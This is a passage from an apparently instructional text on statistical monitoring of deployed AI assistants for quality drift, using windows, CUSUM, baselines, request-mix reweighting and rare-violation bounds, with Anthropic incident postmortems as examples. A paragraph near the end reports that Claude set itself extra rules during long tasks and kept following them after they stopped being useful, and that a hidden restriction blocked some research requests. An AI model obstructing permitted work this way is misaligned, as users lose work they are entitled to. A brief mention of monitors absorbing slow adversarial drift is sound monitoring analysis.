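An operator who uses an adaptive window still has to choose some settings. In *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining*, Sato, de Freitas and colleagues (2021) consider processes that change on several time scales, such as a little every week and a lot every month. They suggest that adaptive windows may suit these processes better than fixed ones, but note that with either kind, the window-size setting affects which changes a method finds.

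### Several windows at once

The simplest way to cover both large and small changes is to run 1-day, 7-day and 28-day windows together and respond to an alarm from any of them. This produces more false alarms than a single window would. If each window alone raises one false alarm a year, the three together can raise up to three, though usually fewer because they share data.

To keep total false alarms to no more than about one a year, the operator can allow each window one every three years. This raises the one-day limit from 33 wrong answers to 35, the 7-day limit from 2.6 standard errors to 3.0, and the 28-day limit from 2.2 to 2.7. After a fall to 87%, the expected 7-day average then crosses its limit after 5.6 days instead of 4.9. The effect is larger for small changes. After a fall to 89%, the expected 28-day average reaches the old limit in 25 days but never quite reaches the new one.

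An operator can also run $K$ CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different error rate. Raising each threshold by $\log K$ preserves the guaranteed average run length, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. With three CUSUMs, the increase is 1.1, which delays detection by about three hours for the CUSUM designed for 20% errors, 1.2 days for the one designed for 13%, and about ten days for the one designed for 11%.

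A generalised likelihood-ratio test goes further and tries every starting point and every possible new error rate. If a share $\hat p$ of the latest $n$ answers is wrong and the baseline is $p_0$, the evidence for a change is

$$n\left[\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{p_0} + (1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The operator calculates this score for every $n$, ignores windows with an error rate below the baseline, and raises an alarm if the largest score exceeds a threshold. The formula puts windows of all lengths on one scale. In the running example, a day with 20% wrong answers scores 8.9, a week with 13% wrong scores 6.5, and 28 days with 11% wrong score 3.0.

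Without a limit on $n$, computation grows with every answer. A window-limited test therefore tries only starting points within the latest $w$ answers. Xie and colleagues note that $w$ has to be at least as large as the detection delay, so an operator who wants to find small changes needs a large $w$. Choosing $w$ is much easier than choosing the length of an ordinary rolling window, because a large $w$ does not dilute a short fault. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes tests of this type as needing a lot of computation, which is hardly a problem at 200 grades a day, though it can be a serious one for a fast sensor.

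Xie and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They estimate the new error rate from the latest $w$ answers and use it in the ordinary CUSUM formula to score the next answer. As long as the estimate excludes the answer being scored, a threshold of $\log\gamma$ still guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$.

The estimation window can be shorter than the detection delay, but an estimate from few answers is imprecise and makes the sum grow more slowly. With one unknown rate and a window of $w$ answers, the average gain per answer falls by about $1/(2w)$. After a rise to 13% errors, a window of 1,000 answers reduces the gain by 11%, and a window of about 108 answers reduces it to zero. The proof also requires the operator to exclude the unchanged rate from the possible estimates, for example by keeping the estimate at or above 11%. Xie and colleagues outline a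 version that runs several estimation windows in parallel, so the operator does not have to find the best $w$.

### Window length in a cooling-fan test

Experiments on other kinds of data show how much the window length can matter. Yamada and Matsutani (2023), in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*, built a detector small enough for a cheap microcontroller. In one test, the detector learned the vibration pattern of an undamaged cooling fan, and from the 120th measurement onwards the data came partly or wholly from a damaged one.

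The detector's window is a checking period that begins when a measurement looks abnormal. The detector collects the next $W$ measurements, updating its summary of the recent data as it goes, and then decides whether that summary differs too much from the original. The table gives the number of measurements between the start of the change and its detection.

| Checking period | Sudden, lasting damage | Damaged readings mixed in gradually | Damage for 50 measurements only |
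|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 161 | 22 |
| 50 | 60 | 157 | 62 |
| 150 | 160 | 257 | not detected |

Lengthening the period from 50 to 150 added exactly 100 measurements to the delay in both lasting cases, since the detector cannot raise an alarm before the period ends. Shortening it from 50 to 10 saved only 7 measurements after the sudden change and made detection slightly slower with the gradual change. In the temporary case, the detector with the 50-measurement period raised its alarm 12 measurements after the damaged readings had stopped.

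Yamada and Matsutani conclude that the right window length depends on the type of change the operator expects, and suggest combining detectors with different window sizes in future work. They report no false-alarm rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shorter periods came with more false alarms. The small differences could also be due to chance, because the experiment used only one stream for each type of change.

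### Fixed and adaptive windows in business records

Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, compared fixed and adaptive windows more systematically. They simulated a company that assesses loan applications and recorded the steps of each application. The resulting 72 logs covered 18 kinds of change, such as adding a step or swapping two steps, and each log contained nine sudden changes at known places.

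The detector compares two adjacent windows of equal size and reports a change if their contents differ significantly for long enough. Maaradji and colleagues scored it with the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes that it found. A perfect score is 1. They tried fixed windows of 25 to 150 applications. The adaptive version enlarges the window when the applications follow many different paths and shrinks it when they follow few. (This is a different rule from ADWIN's, which responds to a difference between the old and new parts.)

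With a fixed window of 25 applications, the F-score was about 0.45 and the average delay was 110 applications. The adaptive version, starting from the same size, scored 0.85 with a delay of 28. The fixed window was slow because it contained too few applications for the statistical test to work properly. With fixed windows of at least 50, the delay was about 40 and grew slowly with window length. The best compromise among the fixed sizes was 100. Much of the adaptive version's advantage at 25 therefore came from correcting a poor starting size.

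In the shortest logs, very long windows sometimes led the detector to treat two changes as one. The changes were 250 applications apart, while two windows of 150 together covered 300.

One of the hardest changes to detect correctly was applications taking one branch of the process more often than before, while the steps stayed the same. Of the changes tested, this is the most like a rise in an AI system's error rate. With a window of 100, random variation in the branch frequencies caused many false alarms. A fixed window of 200 raised the F-score to 0.98. The adaptive version reached 1 when it started from 200, so it still depended on a sensible starting length.

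### An evaluation of 15 detectors

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detection methods, including ADWIN, on six artificial data streams with three known changes each and two real streams, from an electricity market and a computer network. They used two simple classifiers and retrained each on recent data when a detector reported a change. They measured how well the predictions separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

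On the streams with sudden changes, the six window-based detectors all scored 0.60 or 0.61 with the better classifier. Adaptive Random Forest, which combines many decision trees and replaces those that perform badly, scored 0.94. Adaptive Random Forest itself uses ADWIN to decide when a tree needs replacing, so the gap probably comes from the classifiers and how they adapt after an alarm rather than from better detection.

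Khan and Sadaoui knew where the artificial changes were but did not report detection delays or false alarms, so an operator can't use their results to tell which detector gives the best warning. The results on real data also need checking, because FTDD and KSWIN use different statistical tests but have identical scores on both real streams with both classifiers, which may be a copying error.

### Applying the methods to language models

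These experiments tested conventional classifiers, fan vibrations and business records, and their detection delays do not apply to language models. A damaged fan blade changes the whole vibration pattern, while a faulty prompt may raise an assistant's error rate by two or three percentage points, which takes far more observations to detect. The fan test's delay of 53 measurements, about a quarter of a day at 200 grades a day, is therefore probably too short an estimate for an assistant.

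The labels also differ. In Khan and Sadaoui's evaluation, a classifier receives the correct answer after each prediction, so every prediction can contribute to the error rate. Grades for an assistant cover only a sample of its conversations and may arrive days later. If each grade is three days late, a CUSUM that needs five days of grades to detect a change takes eight days.

A company that uses a language model through an API usually cannot retrain it after an alarm, and will want to investigate before changing a prompt or moving to another supplier. A false alarm then takes up staff time, and a detector's good score after automatic retraining is no evidence that it avoids false alarms.

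The calculations for CUSUM, ADWIN and parallel windows carry over more easily because they need only a series of right-or-wrong grades. They assume that the grades are independent, and CUSUM also needs a correct baseline. An operator can test both the false-alarm rate and the delay on its own records. To estimate the false-alarm rate, it runs the detector over a long stable period and counts the alarms. To estimate the delay, it regrades one in 30 right answers as wrong from a chosen day onwards, which raises the error rate from 10% to 13%, and measures how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. Repeating this from many starting days gives the average delay.

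## Choosing the baseline and allowing for a changing mix of requests

The operator has to choose a baseline as well as a window. They can compare a rolling 7-day window with a fixed baseline, such as the assistant's first month in use, or with a moving baseline, such as the 28 days just before the window. An auditor using snapshots has the same choice and can compare June's result with the original audit's or with March's.

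*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, defines moving and fixed baselines for a numbered stream of observations. With a moving baseline, the operator compares observations $t-W$ to $t-1$ with observations $t$ to $t+W-1$, then increases $t$ and repeats the test. With a fixed baseline, the operator compares each new batch with a single set collected before any drift. This takes much less computation in a large system.

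*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) allows the baseline to be a past measurement, a distribution of answers specified in advance, or a single correct answer. An operator who has promised customers 88% accuracy can compare every window with that figure, which has no sampling error and does not drift.

### A slow decline

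Suppose the assistant's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 0.1 points a week, or about 5 points a year. Every 28 days, the operator compares the latest 28 days with the 28 days before. At 200 graded answers a day, the standard error is 0.40 points for each average and 0.57 points for the difference between them. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors, a fall of 1.7 points is needed to raise an alarm, but the expected fall from one period to the next is only 0.4 points. The chance that none of the year's twelve comparisons raises an alarm is nearly 90%.

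An operator who keeps the first 28 days as a fixed baseline has the same threshold of 1.7 points, but the expected difference grows by 0.1 points every week and reaches the threshold about 17 weeks after the baseline period ends.

If accuracy falls by $r$ points a week and the midpoints of the window and the baseline are $L$ weeks apart, the expected difference in accuracy is $rL$. A moving baseline keeps $L$ constant, so the expected difference doesn't grow, however long the decline lasts.

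The operator can increase $L$ by leaving a gap between the moving baseline and the window. Sato and colleagues describe such a method for finding gradual changes in business processes, but warn that the gap's length is hard to choose because some settings miss some changes. A baseline from exactly 52 weeks earlier would show the whole 5-point fall and also cancel seasonal effects, such as students' questions before exams, but few assistants run on the same model for a year.

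### Agents that learn

A moving baseline is useful when behaviour is supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that answered questions from their own stored notes and learned new answers by asking one another. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, such as today's weather. Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the questions with changing answers, which is chance level. Agents that gave more weight to recent notes did much better.

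Helm and colleagues then summarised the group's answers at each step as one number, $S_t$, so that steps with similar answers had similar numbers. An alarm went off whenever $S_t$ was outside

$$\hat\mu_t \pm k\,\hat\sigma_t$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the baseline, and $k$ sets how strict the rule is. With a fixed baseline of steps 100 to 300, the number drifted steadily below the mean and caused repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, it stayed mostly within the limits.

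The fixed baseline did badly here partly because the number registers any change in the answers, good or bad. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a distance between two sets of answers has the same limitation, since it shows how far behaviour has moved but not whether the move is desirable. An operator who grades accuracy and responds only to falls can keep a fixed baseline without raising alarms when learning improves the answers. The experiment also differs from live monitoring because the researchers calculated the numbers from all the steps together, including later ones.

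The disadvantage of a moving baseline is that a lasting change soon becomes part of it. Helm and colleagues prove that once the whole baseline comes after a sudden, lasting change, an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had changed. In the running example, suppose the operator compares the latest 7 days with the 28 days before them, and accuracy drops from 90% to 87%. The threshold is 2.7 points, and the expected difference exceeds it only on the daily readings 7, 8 and 9 days after the drop. By day 35 the expected difference is zero, although accuracy is still 87%. CUSUM doesn't solve this, because evidence of the drop builds up only until the whole baseline comes after it.

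Helm and colleagues also found that a moving baseline can absorb a harmful change that happens slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate adaptation and detect harmful drift from every adversary.

### Keeping both baselines

An operator can compare the same window with a fixed baseline and a moving one. The combination of results is informative.

| Below the fixed baseline | Below the moving baseline | Likeliest explanation |
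|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a recent fall |
| yes | no | a slow decline, or an older fall that nobody repaired |
| no | yes | a recent fall that followed an improvement |
| no | no | no fall large enough to detect |

As with several windows at once, each comparison needs a somewhat stricter threshold to keep false alarms down.

Random error in a fixed baseline is a bigger problem than in a moving one because it affects every later comparison. If the rate measured in the first four weeks was by chance 90.6% when the true rate was 90%, every later window will look 0.6 points worse than it should, and false alarms will recur. Using the first twelve weeks instead of the first four reduces the baseline's standard error from 0.40 points to 0.23, provided the assistant was stable for that long.

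If a moving baseline includes days with faults, they lower it and make the next fault harder to detect. After an alarm, the operator should therefore stop moving the baseline forward until someone has investigated, and then leave out any days with a fault.

### Resetting a baseline after a release

Suppose a new model raises the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 93%. If a fault later lowers it by 3 points, accuracy returns to 90%, and a comparison with the old baseline won't reveal the fault. A new model can also score lower for a reason the operator has accepted, such as a lower price, and the old baseline will cause alarms every week. In both cases the operator needs a new baseline.

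Until the new baseline has enough data, comparisons are less sensitive. For a 7-day window, a threshold of three standard errors is 3.4 points if the baseline also covers 7 days, 2.7 points if it covers 28, and 2.4 points if the operator knows the baseline rate exactly.

Resetting the baseline at a release also makes any fault that arrived with the release part of the new baseline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes such a case. On April 16, the day it released the Claude Opus 4.7 model, the company introduced its instruction to make Claude less wordy. A customer who started a new baseline for Opus 4.7 that day would have collected four days of data with the harmful instruction in place. When Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, the assistant would have appeared to improve against that baseline.

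The older models could have revealed the problem, because the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which had not been replaced. A fall in their accuracy on April 16 could not have come from the new model, so it would have pointed to something else in the product. Anthropic eventually found the cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop mentioned earlier, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

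Resetting the baseline repeatedly can also hide a slow decline. If each of ten releases lowers accuracy by half a point and the operator resets the baseline every time, accuracy falls by 5 points without triggering an alarm. It is safer to test each new version against the old one on the same questions before resetting, and to keep the original baseline as a long-term record.

In a gradual rollout, only some users get the new version at first, so the operator can use the old version's answers from the same days as a baseline. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. If the operator assigns users to versions at random, a change in what people ask affects both versions alike. If the operator also grades 100 answers from each version every day, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.1 points after two weeks.

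### When the mix of requests changes

Accuracy can fall even if the assistant answers every kind of request as well as before. Suppose it gets 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones right. When 80% of requests are easy, overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$$

If the share of easy requests drops to 70%, accuracy drops to 87.5%. The expected 7-day average is then just below its alarm line of 87.6%, so the operator will probably get an alarm and may look for a nonexistent fault in the model.

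A changing mix can also hide a real decline, which is a more dangerous error. If the share of easy requests rises to 90%, accuracy should rise to 92.5%. But if the assistant also gets 2.5 points worse at both easy and hard requests, overall accuracy stays at 90% and the operator sees no change.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of drift research, gives the usual names for the two causes. A change in the inputs is virtual drift, and a change in the outcome for a given input is real drift. The names are a little misleading for an operator, since both kinds affect users, but the two need different repairs.

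The operator can measure the mix without grading any answers. If a program sorts each day's 100,000 conversations into easy and hard, the daily share of hard requests has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so a move from 20% to 30% is obvious within a day.

To remove the effect of the mix, the operator measures accuracy separately for each kind of request and combines the results with fixed weights:

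$$A_{\text{std}} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

Here $a_g$ is the current accuracy on requests of kind $g$, and $w_g$ is the share of that kind in a standard mix, such as the mix during the baseline period. With weights of 80% and 20%, the assistant above scores 90% both before and after the change in mix.

Reweighting can increase random error if one kind of request becomes rare. When 70% of requests are easy, a daily sample of 200 answers contains 140 to easy requests and 60 to hard ones, and the reweighted figure has a standard error of 1.9 points. If only 5% of requests are easy, the sample contains about 10 answers to easy requests, which still carry 80% of the weight, and the standard error rises to 5.6 points. The operator can avoid this by sorting requests by difficulty before grading and always grading 160 answers to easy requests and 40 to hard ones.

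### Dividing a fall between mix and behaviour

The operator can also reweight in the other direction and calculate what the old assistant would have scored on the new mix. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this by multiplying each old result by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. For easy requests the ratio is $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$, and for hard ones it is $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$. The predicted error rate is

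$$0.8 \times 0.875 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 1.5 \times 30\% = 12.5\%$$

If the observed error rate is also 12.5%, the new mix is enough to explain the fall.

Often both the mix and the behaviour have changed. Suppose the mix moves to 70/30 while accuracy falls to 94% on easy requests and 65% on hard ones. Overall accuracy is now 85.3%, 4.7 points below the original 90%. The change in behaviour accounts for 1.8 points of this drop if the operator compares the old and new accuracies at the old mix, and 2.2 points if the operator compares them at the new mix.

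Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare both periods at a shared mix, in which a request has a large weight only if it is common in both periods. If a kind of request has frequency $p$ in the old period and $q$ in the new one, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{pq}{p+q}$$

In the example, the shared mix is about 76% easy and 24% hard. The method attributes 2.0 points of the fall to behaviour and 2.7 to the mix.

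That is close to the simpler answers, so the choice of method hardly matters when the mix moves by 10 points. It matters much more when users start sending a kind of request that is missing from the baseline. Suppose 10% of requests now include a photograph, which the assistant could not accept before, and it gets 60% of these right. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Reweighting cannot handle the photograph requests, because it requires every kind of request to occur in the baseline data. These requests have zero weight in the shared mix, so Cai and colleagues report their effect as a separate term and suggest collecting more examples of the new kind. The operator should report both figures, 90% for the old kinds of request and 87% for all current requests.

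All of these calculations assume that the operator sorts requests correctly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows the effect of getting this wrong in models that predict which customers will leave a service. Reweighting the old results predicted a model's new performance accurately when the customers themselves had changed, but the error was much larger when a fault in combining data tables only made them look less active than they were.

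A similar fault could affect an assistant if a bug cut off half of the hard prompts and the sorting program counted them as easy because they looked short. If the assistant gets 30% of the shortened prompts right, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. But the mix now appears to be 90% easy, so the reweighting formula predicts a rise to 92.5%. The operator should check why the mix has changed before using the change to explain a fall in accuracy.

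Requests can change within a category even when they are sorted correctly. For example, hard requests may become harder while their share stays at 20%. A probe set helps distinguish this from a change in the AI's behaviour.

### Faults that affect few requests

Some faults affect only a small part of the traffic. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 50% for 1% of requests, the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 points, to 10.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 45,000 graded answers, even if the baseline is known exactly. At 200 a day, this takes more than seven months.

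About ten grades from the affected group are enough. If the operator raises an alarm when at least four of ten answers are wrong, the chance of a false alarm is 1.3% and the chance of detecting the fault is 83%. A random daily sample of 200 contains about two answers from the group, so collecting ten takes five days. Sampling the group deliberately takes less than a day.

But the operator rarely knows in advance which group to examine. If the operator applies the same test to 100 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. Helm and colleagues mention the same problem for anyone who monitors many agents one by one. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator can grade 19 answers from each group and raise an alarm at eight or more wrong. This test still has an 82% chance of detecting the fault. It requires 1,900 grades, or nine to ten days of work, and produces a false alarm about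 once a year.

Searching 100 groups therefore takes far fewer grades than detecting a change in the overall rate, but only if one of the groups matches the requests that the fault affects. If the fault affects half of the requests in a group, the group's error rate rises to 30% instead of 50%, and the operator needs about 50 grades per group. If it affects 1% of the requests in every group, grouping does not help.

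It helps to record each request's topic along with technical details such as the server that handled it, the software version, the length of the conversation and the time since the user's previous message. The operator can then use these details to regroup answers that people have already graded. If a group looks bad, the operator needs to test it on fresh answers, because among many possible groupings some will look bad by chance.

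### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

One of three overlapping faults sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Routing fault begins and affects 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| August 25 | A server misconfiguration starts to corrupt some output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
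| August 26 | New code for choosing words exposes a compiler bug, which affects Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models |
| August 29 | A load-balancing change increases the share of misrouted requests, and complaints spike |
| August 31 | Misrouting reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and removes the new code from Haiku 3.5 |
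| September 12 | Anthropic removes the new code from Opus 3 |
| September 18 | The routing fix reaches the last outside platform |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the root causes by September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

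The routing fault was hard to see in the overall error rate when it affected few requests. Anthropic did not publish the error rate for misrouted requests, so this example assumes it rose from 10% to 50%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points, and the operator needs about 70,000 grades to detect the change. If 16% are misrouted, it rises by 6.4 points, and about 200 grades are enough. But 16% was the peak for a single hour, so a full day's sample would have shown a smaller rise.

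The share of people affected was much larger than the share of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If every request had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests, which a coding session can easily produce. According to a notice quoted by Willison (2025), the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That fairly describes the month's traffic but gives little idea of how many customers had a bad answer.

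Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because the evaluations were noisy and partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. It adds that the three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change because it seemed routine.

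Anthropic's plan to run evaluations continuously on its production systems suggests another reason. Test questions that take a different route from users' requests cannot reveal a routing fault. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 test questions a day along the same route as its customers' requests, about eight a day would have reached the wrong servers during the first weeks.

All three faults depended on which servers or chips handled a request, so grouping by topic would have done little to isolate them. Grouping by server type would have isolated the misrouted requests. Under the same assumption about errors, about ten grades from short requests on the servers meant for long ones would have been enough. Comparing platforms could also have helped, because misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which made those requests a nearly unaffected baseline from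 the same weeks.

The corrupted output was much easier to test for. Some English-speaking users found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. A program can search every reply for such characters without human grading, and Anthropic has since added a test of this kind to its deployment process. The compiler bug was harder to identify because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

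### Faults in 2026

Besides the instruction to be less wordy, the postmortem of April 2026 describes two changes that lowered quality in Claude Code and two related products:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Once a user returned, Claude lost its earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.

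As in 2025, the three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, and Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce what users reported. But this time the API and the servers that run the models were working properly, so probes sent to the API would have found nothing, and a monitor had to test the whole product to detect the faults.

Anthropic had found in tests that reducing reasoning slightly lowered intelligence and made answers much faster, and it had judged the trade-off worthwhile, so a better monitor would not have prevented the decision. For an outside customer, though, the choice of baseline would have mattered. By April 1, a moving baseline covering the previous 28 days would have contained only data from after the change. A fixed baseline from February would still have shown any decline.

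The idle-session bug is an example of a partial fault. An operator who grouped sessions by their longest pause could have compared those with pauses over an hour to the rest. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid it in most of their sessions. It took them over a week to find the cause.

Users continued to complain later in the year, saying that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged that, when Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June, it had restricted some requests about language-model research without telling users. The company withdrew the hidden restriction after two days.

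Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude can set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic found this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. The reply is not a postmortem, and the report gives no error rates or affected shares for either problem. A customer could group requests by topic to look for the hidden restriction, and by task length to look for the excessive caution.

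## Detecting rare failures

The severe violations in the running example occur about once in 100,000 conversations. A daily sample of 200 answers, which is enough to follow accuracy, would include a severe violation about once every 500 days. How much an operator can learn about failures this rare depends on exposure, the number of opportunities for a failure to occur. Screening all 100,000 conversations from one day gives the same exposure as checking 1,000 a day for 100 days.

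Violations also rise with traffic. If people use the assistant twice as much, violations double even though each conversation is as safe as before. The operator should therefore track violations per conversation screened, and might define a window as the latest million conversations instead of the latest ten days.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the operator checks $n$ independent conversations and finds no violations. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

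$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials.

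The operator needs 300,000 conversations without a violation to support a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 100,000. That takes 3 days if the operator screens every conversation and 300 days if it screens 1,000 a day. After 28 days without a violation at 1,000 a day, the upper bound on the rate is still 1 in 9,333, which would mean nearly 11 violations a day across all the assistant's conversations.

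Any violation during the test raises the number of conversations required.

| Violations found | Conversations needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Full screening | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3 days | 300 days |
| 1 | 474,000 | 4.7 days | 474 days |
| 2 | 630,000 | 6.3 days | 630 days |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 10.5 days | 1,051 days |

The operator has to choose a row before starting. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of passing the first test, which requires no violations in 300,000 conversations, is 5%. Letting the operator extend the sample to 474,000 after finding one violation raises the total chance of passing to 7.6%.

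An assistant also needs a true violation rate far below the limit to pass reliably. At a rate of 1 in a million conversations, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300,000 conversations without a violation.

When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much when monitoring an AI system. If the screen catches only 90% of violations, 300,000 conversations with no flagged violations support a violation rate below 1 in 90,000.

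### How long a doubling takes to show

When violations are rare and independent, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. If the operator expects $\mu$ violations, the chance of seeing exactly $k$ is

$$P(N=k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

Suppose the operator wants to detect a doubling from one violation a day to two, with at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detection. Twelve days of full screening are enough. The operator expects 12 violations at the original rate and raises an alarm at 20 or more. The chance of an alarm is 2.1% if the rate is unchanged and 82% if it has doubled. With 7 days of data, the alarm limit would be 14 violations and the chance of detecting the doubling would be 54%.

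If violations are ten times rarer, the same test takes 120 days. If the rate stays at 1 in 100,000 but the operator screens only 1,000 conversations a day, it takes 1,200 days, more than three years.

Detecting a larger increase takes much less exposure. The next table gives the days needed under the same error limits, with full screening and a usual rate of one violation a day.

| True rate compared with usual | Days needed |
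|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 40 |
| 2 times | 12 |
| 3 times | 4 |
| 5 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 1 |

These figures assume that the operator knows the usual rate. If the operator has to estimate it from an earlier period of equal length, each period needs to be about twice as long. The figures also apply to a single test, not to a 12-day count that the operator recalculates every morning.

### Gaps between violations

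Most days have only a few violations, so a daily count is a coarse measurement. The operator can instead record the gap between consecutive violations. If the rate is constant, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a gap is shorter than $x$ is $1-e^{-\lambda x}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate. The gap can be measured in days or, better, in conversations.

Hospitals use such charts to track infections. In an example reproduced in *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines*, a team plotted the days between bloodstream infections, arguing that this has more power for rare events than conventional methods based on proportions. Walberg and Brustad (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, counted the operations between serious surgical infections at a Norwegian hospital trust so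 that managers could see clusters of infections.

A single gap between violations is weak evidence, however. To limit false alarms to one a year, the operator in the running example would have to react only when two violations occur within about 274 conversations, or four minutes, of each other. If the violation rate doubled, a gap that short would still take 91 days to occur on average.

*Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a more sensitive chart, which measures the time until the $r$-th violation. With $r = 5$ and the same rate of false alarms, the average delay falls to 17 days. With $r = 10$, it falls to about 10 days, and the alarm goes off when ten violations occur within 4.9 days.

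Poisson CUSUM avoids having to choose a group size. It applies the running sum described earlier to counts of violations. If the operator is looking for a doubling, a stretch with $N$ violations where $\mu$ were expected changes the sum by

$$N\log 2 - \mu$$

After dividing by $\log 2$, each violation adds 1 to the score and each expected violation subtracts 1.44, and the score never drops below zero. In the running example, the operator subtracts 1.44 for every 100,000 conversations screened. An alarm limit of about 6.5 gives one false alarm a year and detects a doubling of the violation rate in about ten days. Ten violations in two days would trigger the alarm.

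*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a simpler chart for hospitals that keeps a running total of observed events minus expected ones. The chart shows the general trend but has no alarm limit.

If violations are ten times rarer, a limit of about 3.6 still gives one false alarm a year, and the average delay is 46 days. This is much shorter than the 120 days of the single test, mainly because the operator accepts more false alarms. Repeating the 120-day test on successive periods would produce one false alarm in about 15 years.

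### Lessons from vaccine safety

Health authorities face a similar problem when a new vaccine may cause a rare side effect. They know roughly how often the condition occurs without the vaccine, new data arrive every week, and waiting for a final analysis could harm people. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the team that developed such monitoring for the US Vaccine Safety Datalink chose sequential tests because it planned to test the data weekly.

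The most common method is now the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 surveillance systems and found that 44% used the Poisson version and 24% the version for binomial data. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) explains the Poisson version. If $c_t$ is the number of events since surveillance began and $\mu_t$ is the expected number, the evidence for an increased rate is

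$$LLR_t = c_t\log\frac{c_t}{\mu_t} - (c_t-\mu_t)$$

when $c_t$ is greater than $\mu_t$, and zero otherwise. Surveillance ends with an alarm if this figure reaches a critical value, or without one if $\mu_t$ reaches an upper limit chosen at the start. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts calculate the critical value before surveillance begins, from the acceptable false-alarm probability and the planned checks. That probability covers the whole period, however often the analysts look.

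Suppose the critical value is 3. After 12 days in the running example, 21 violations would give a score of 2.8 and 22 would give 3.3, so only 22 would raise an alarm. If the violation rate doubled on the first day, the expected score would reach 3 in about 8 days.

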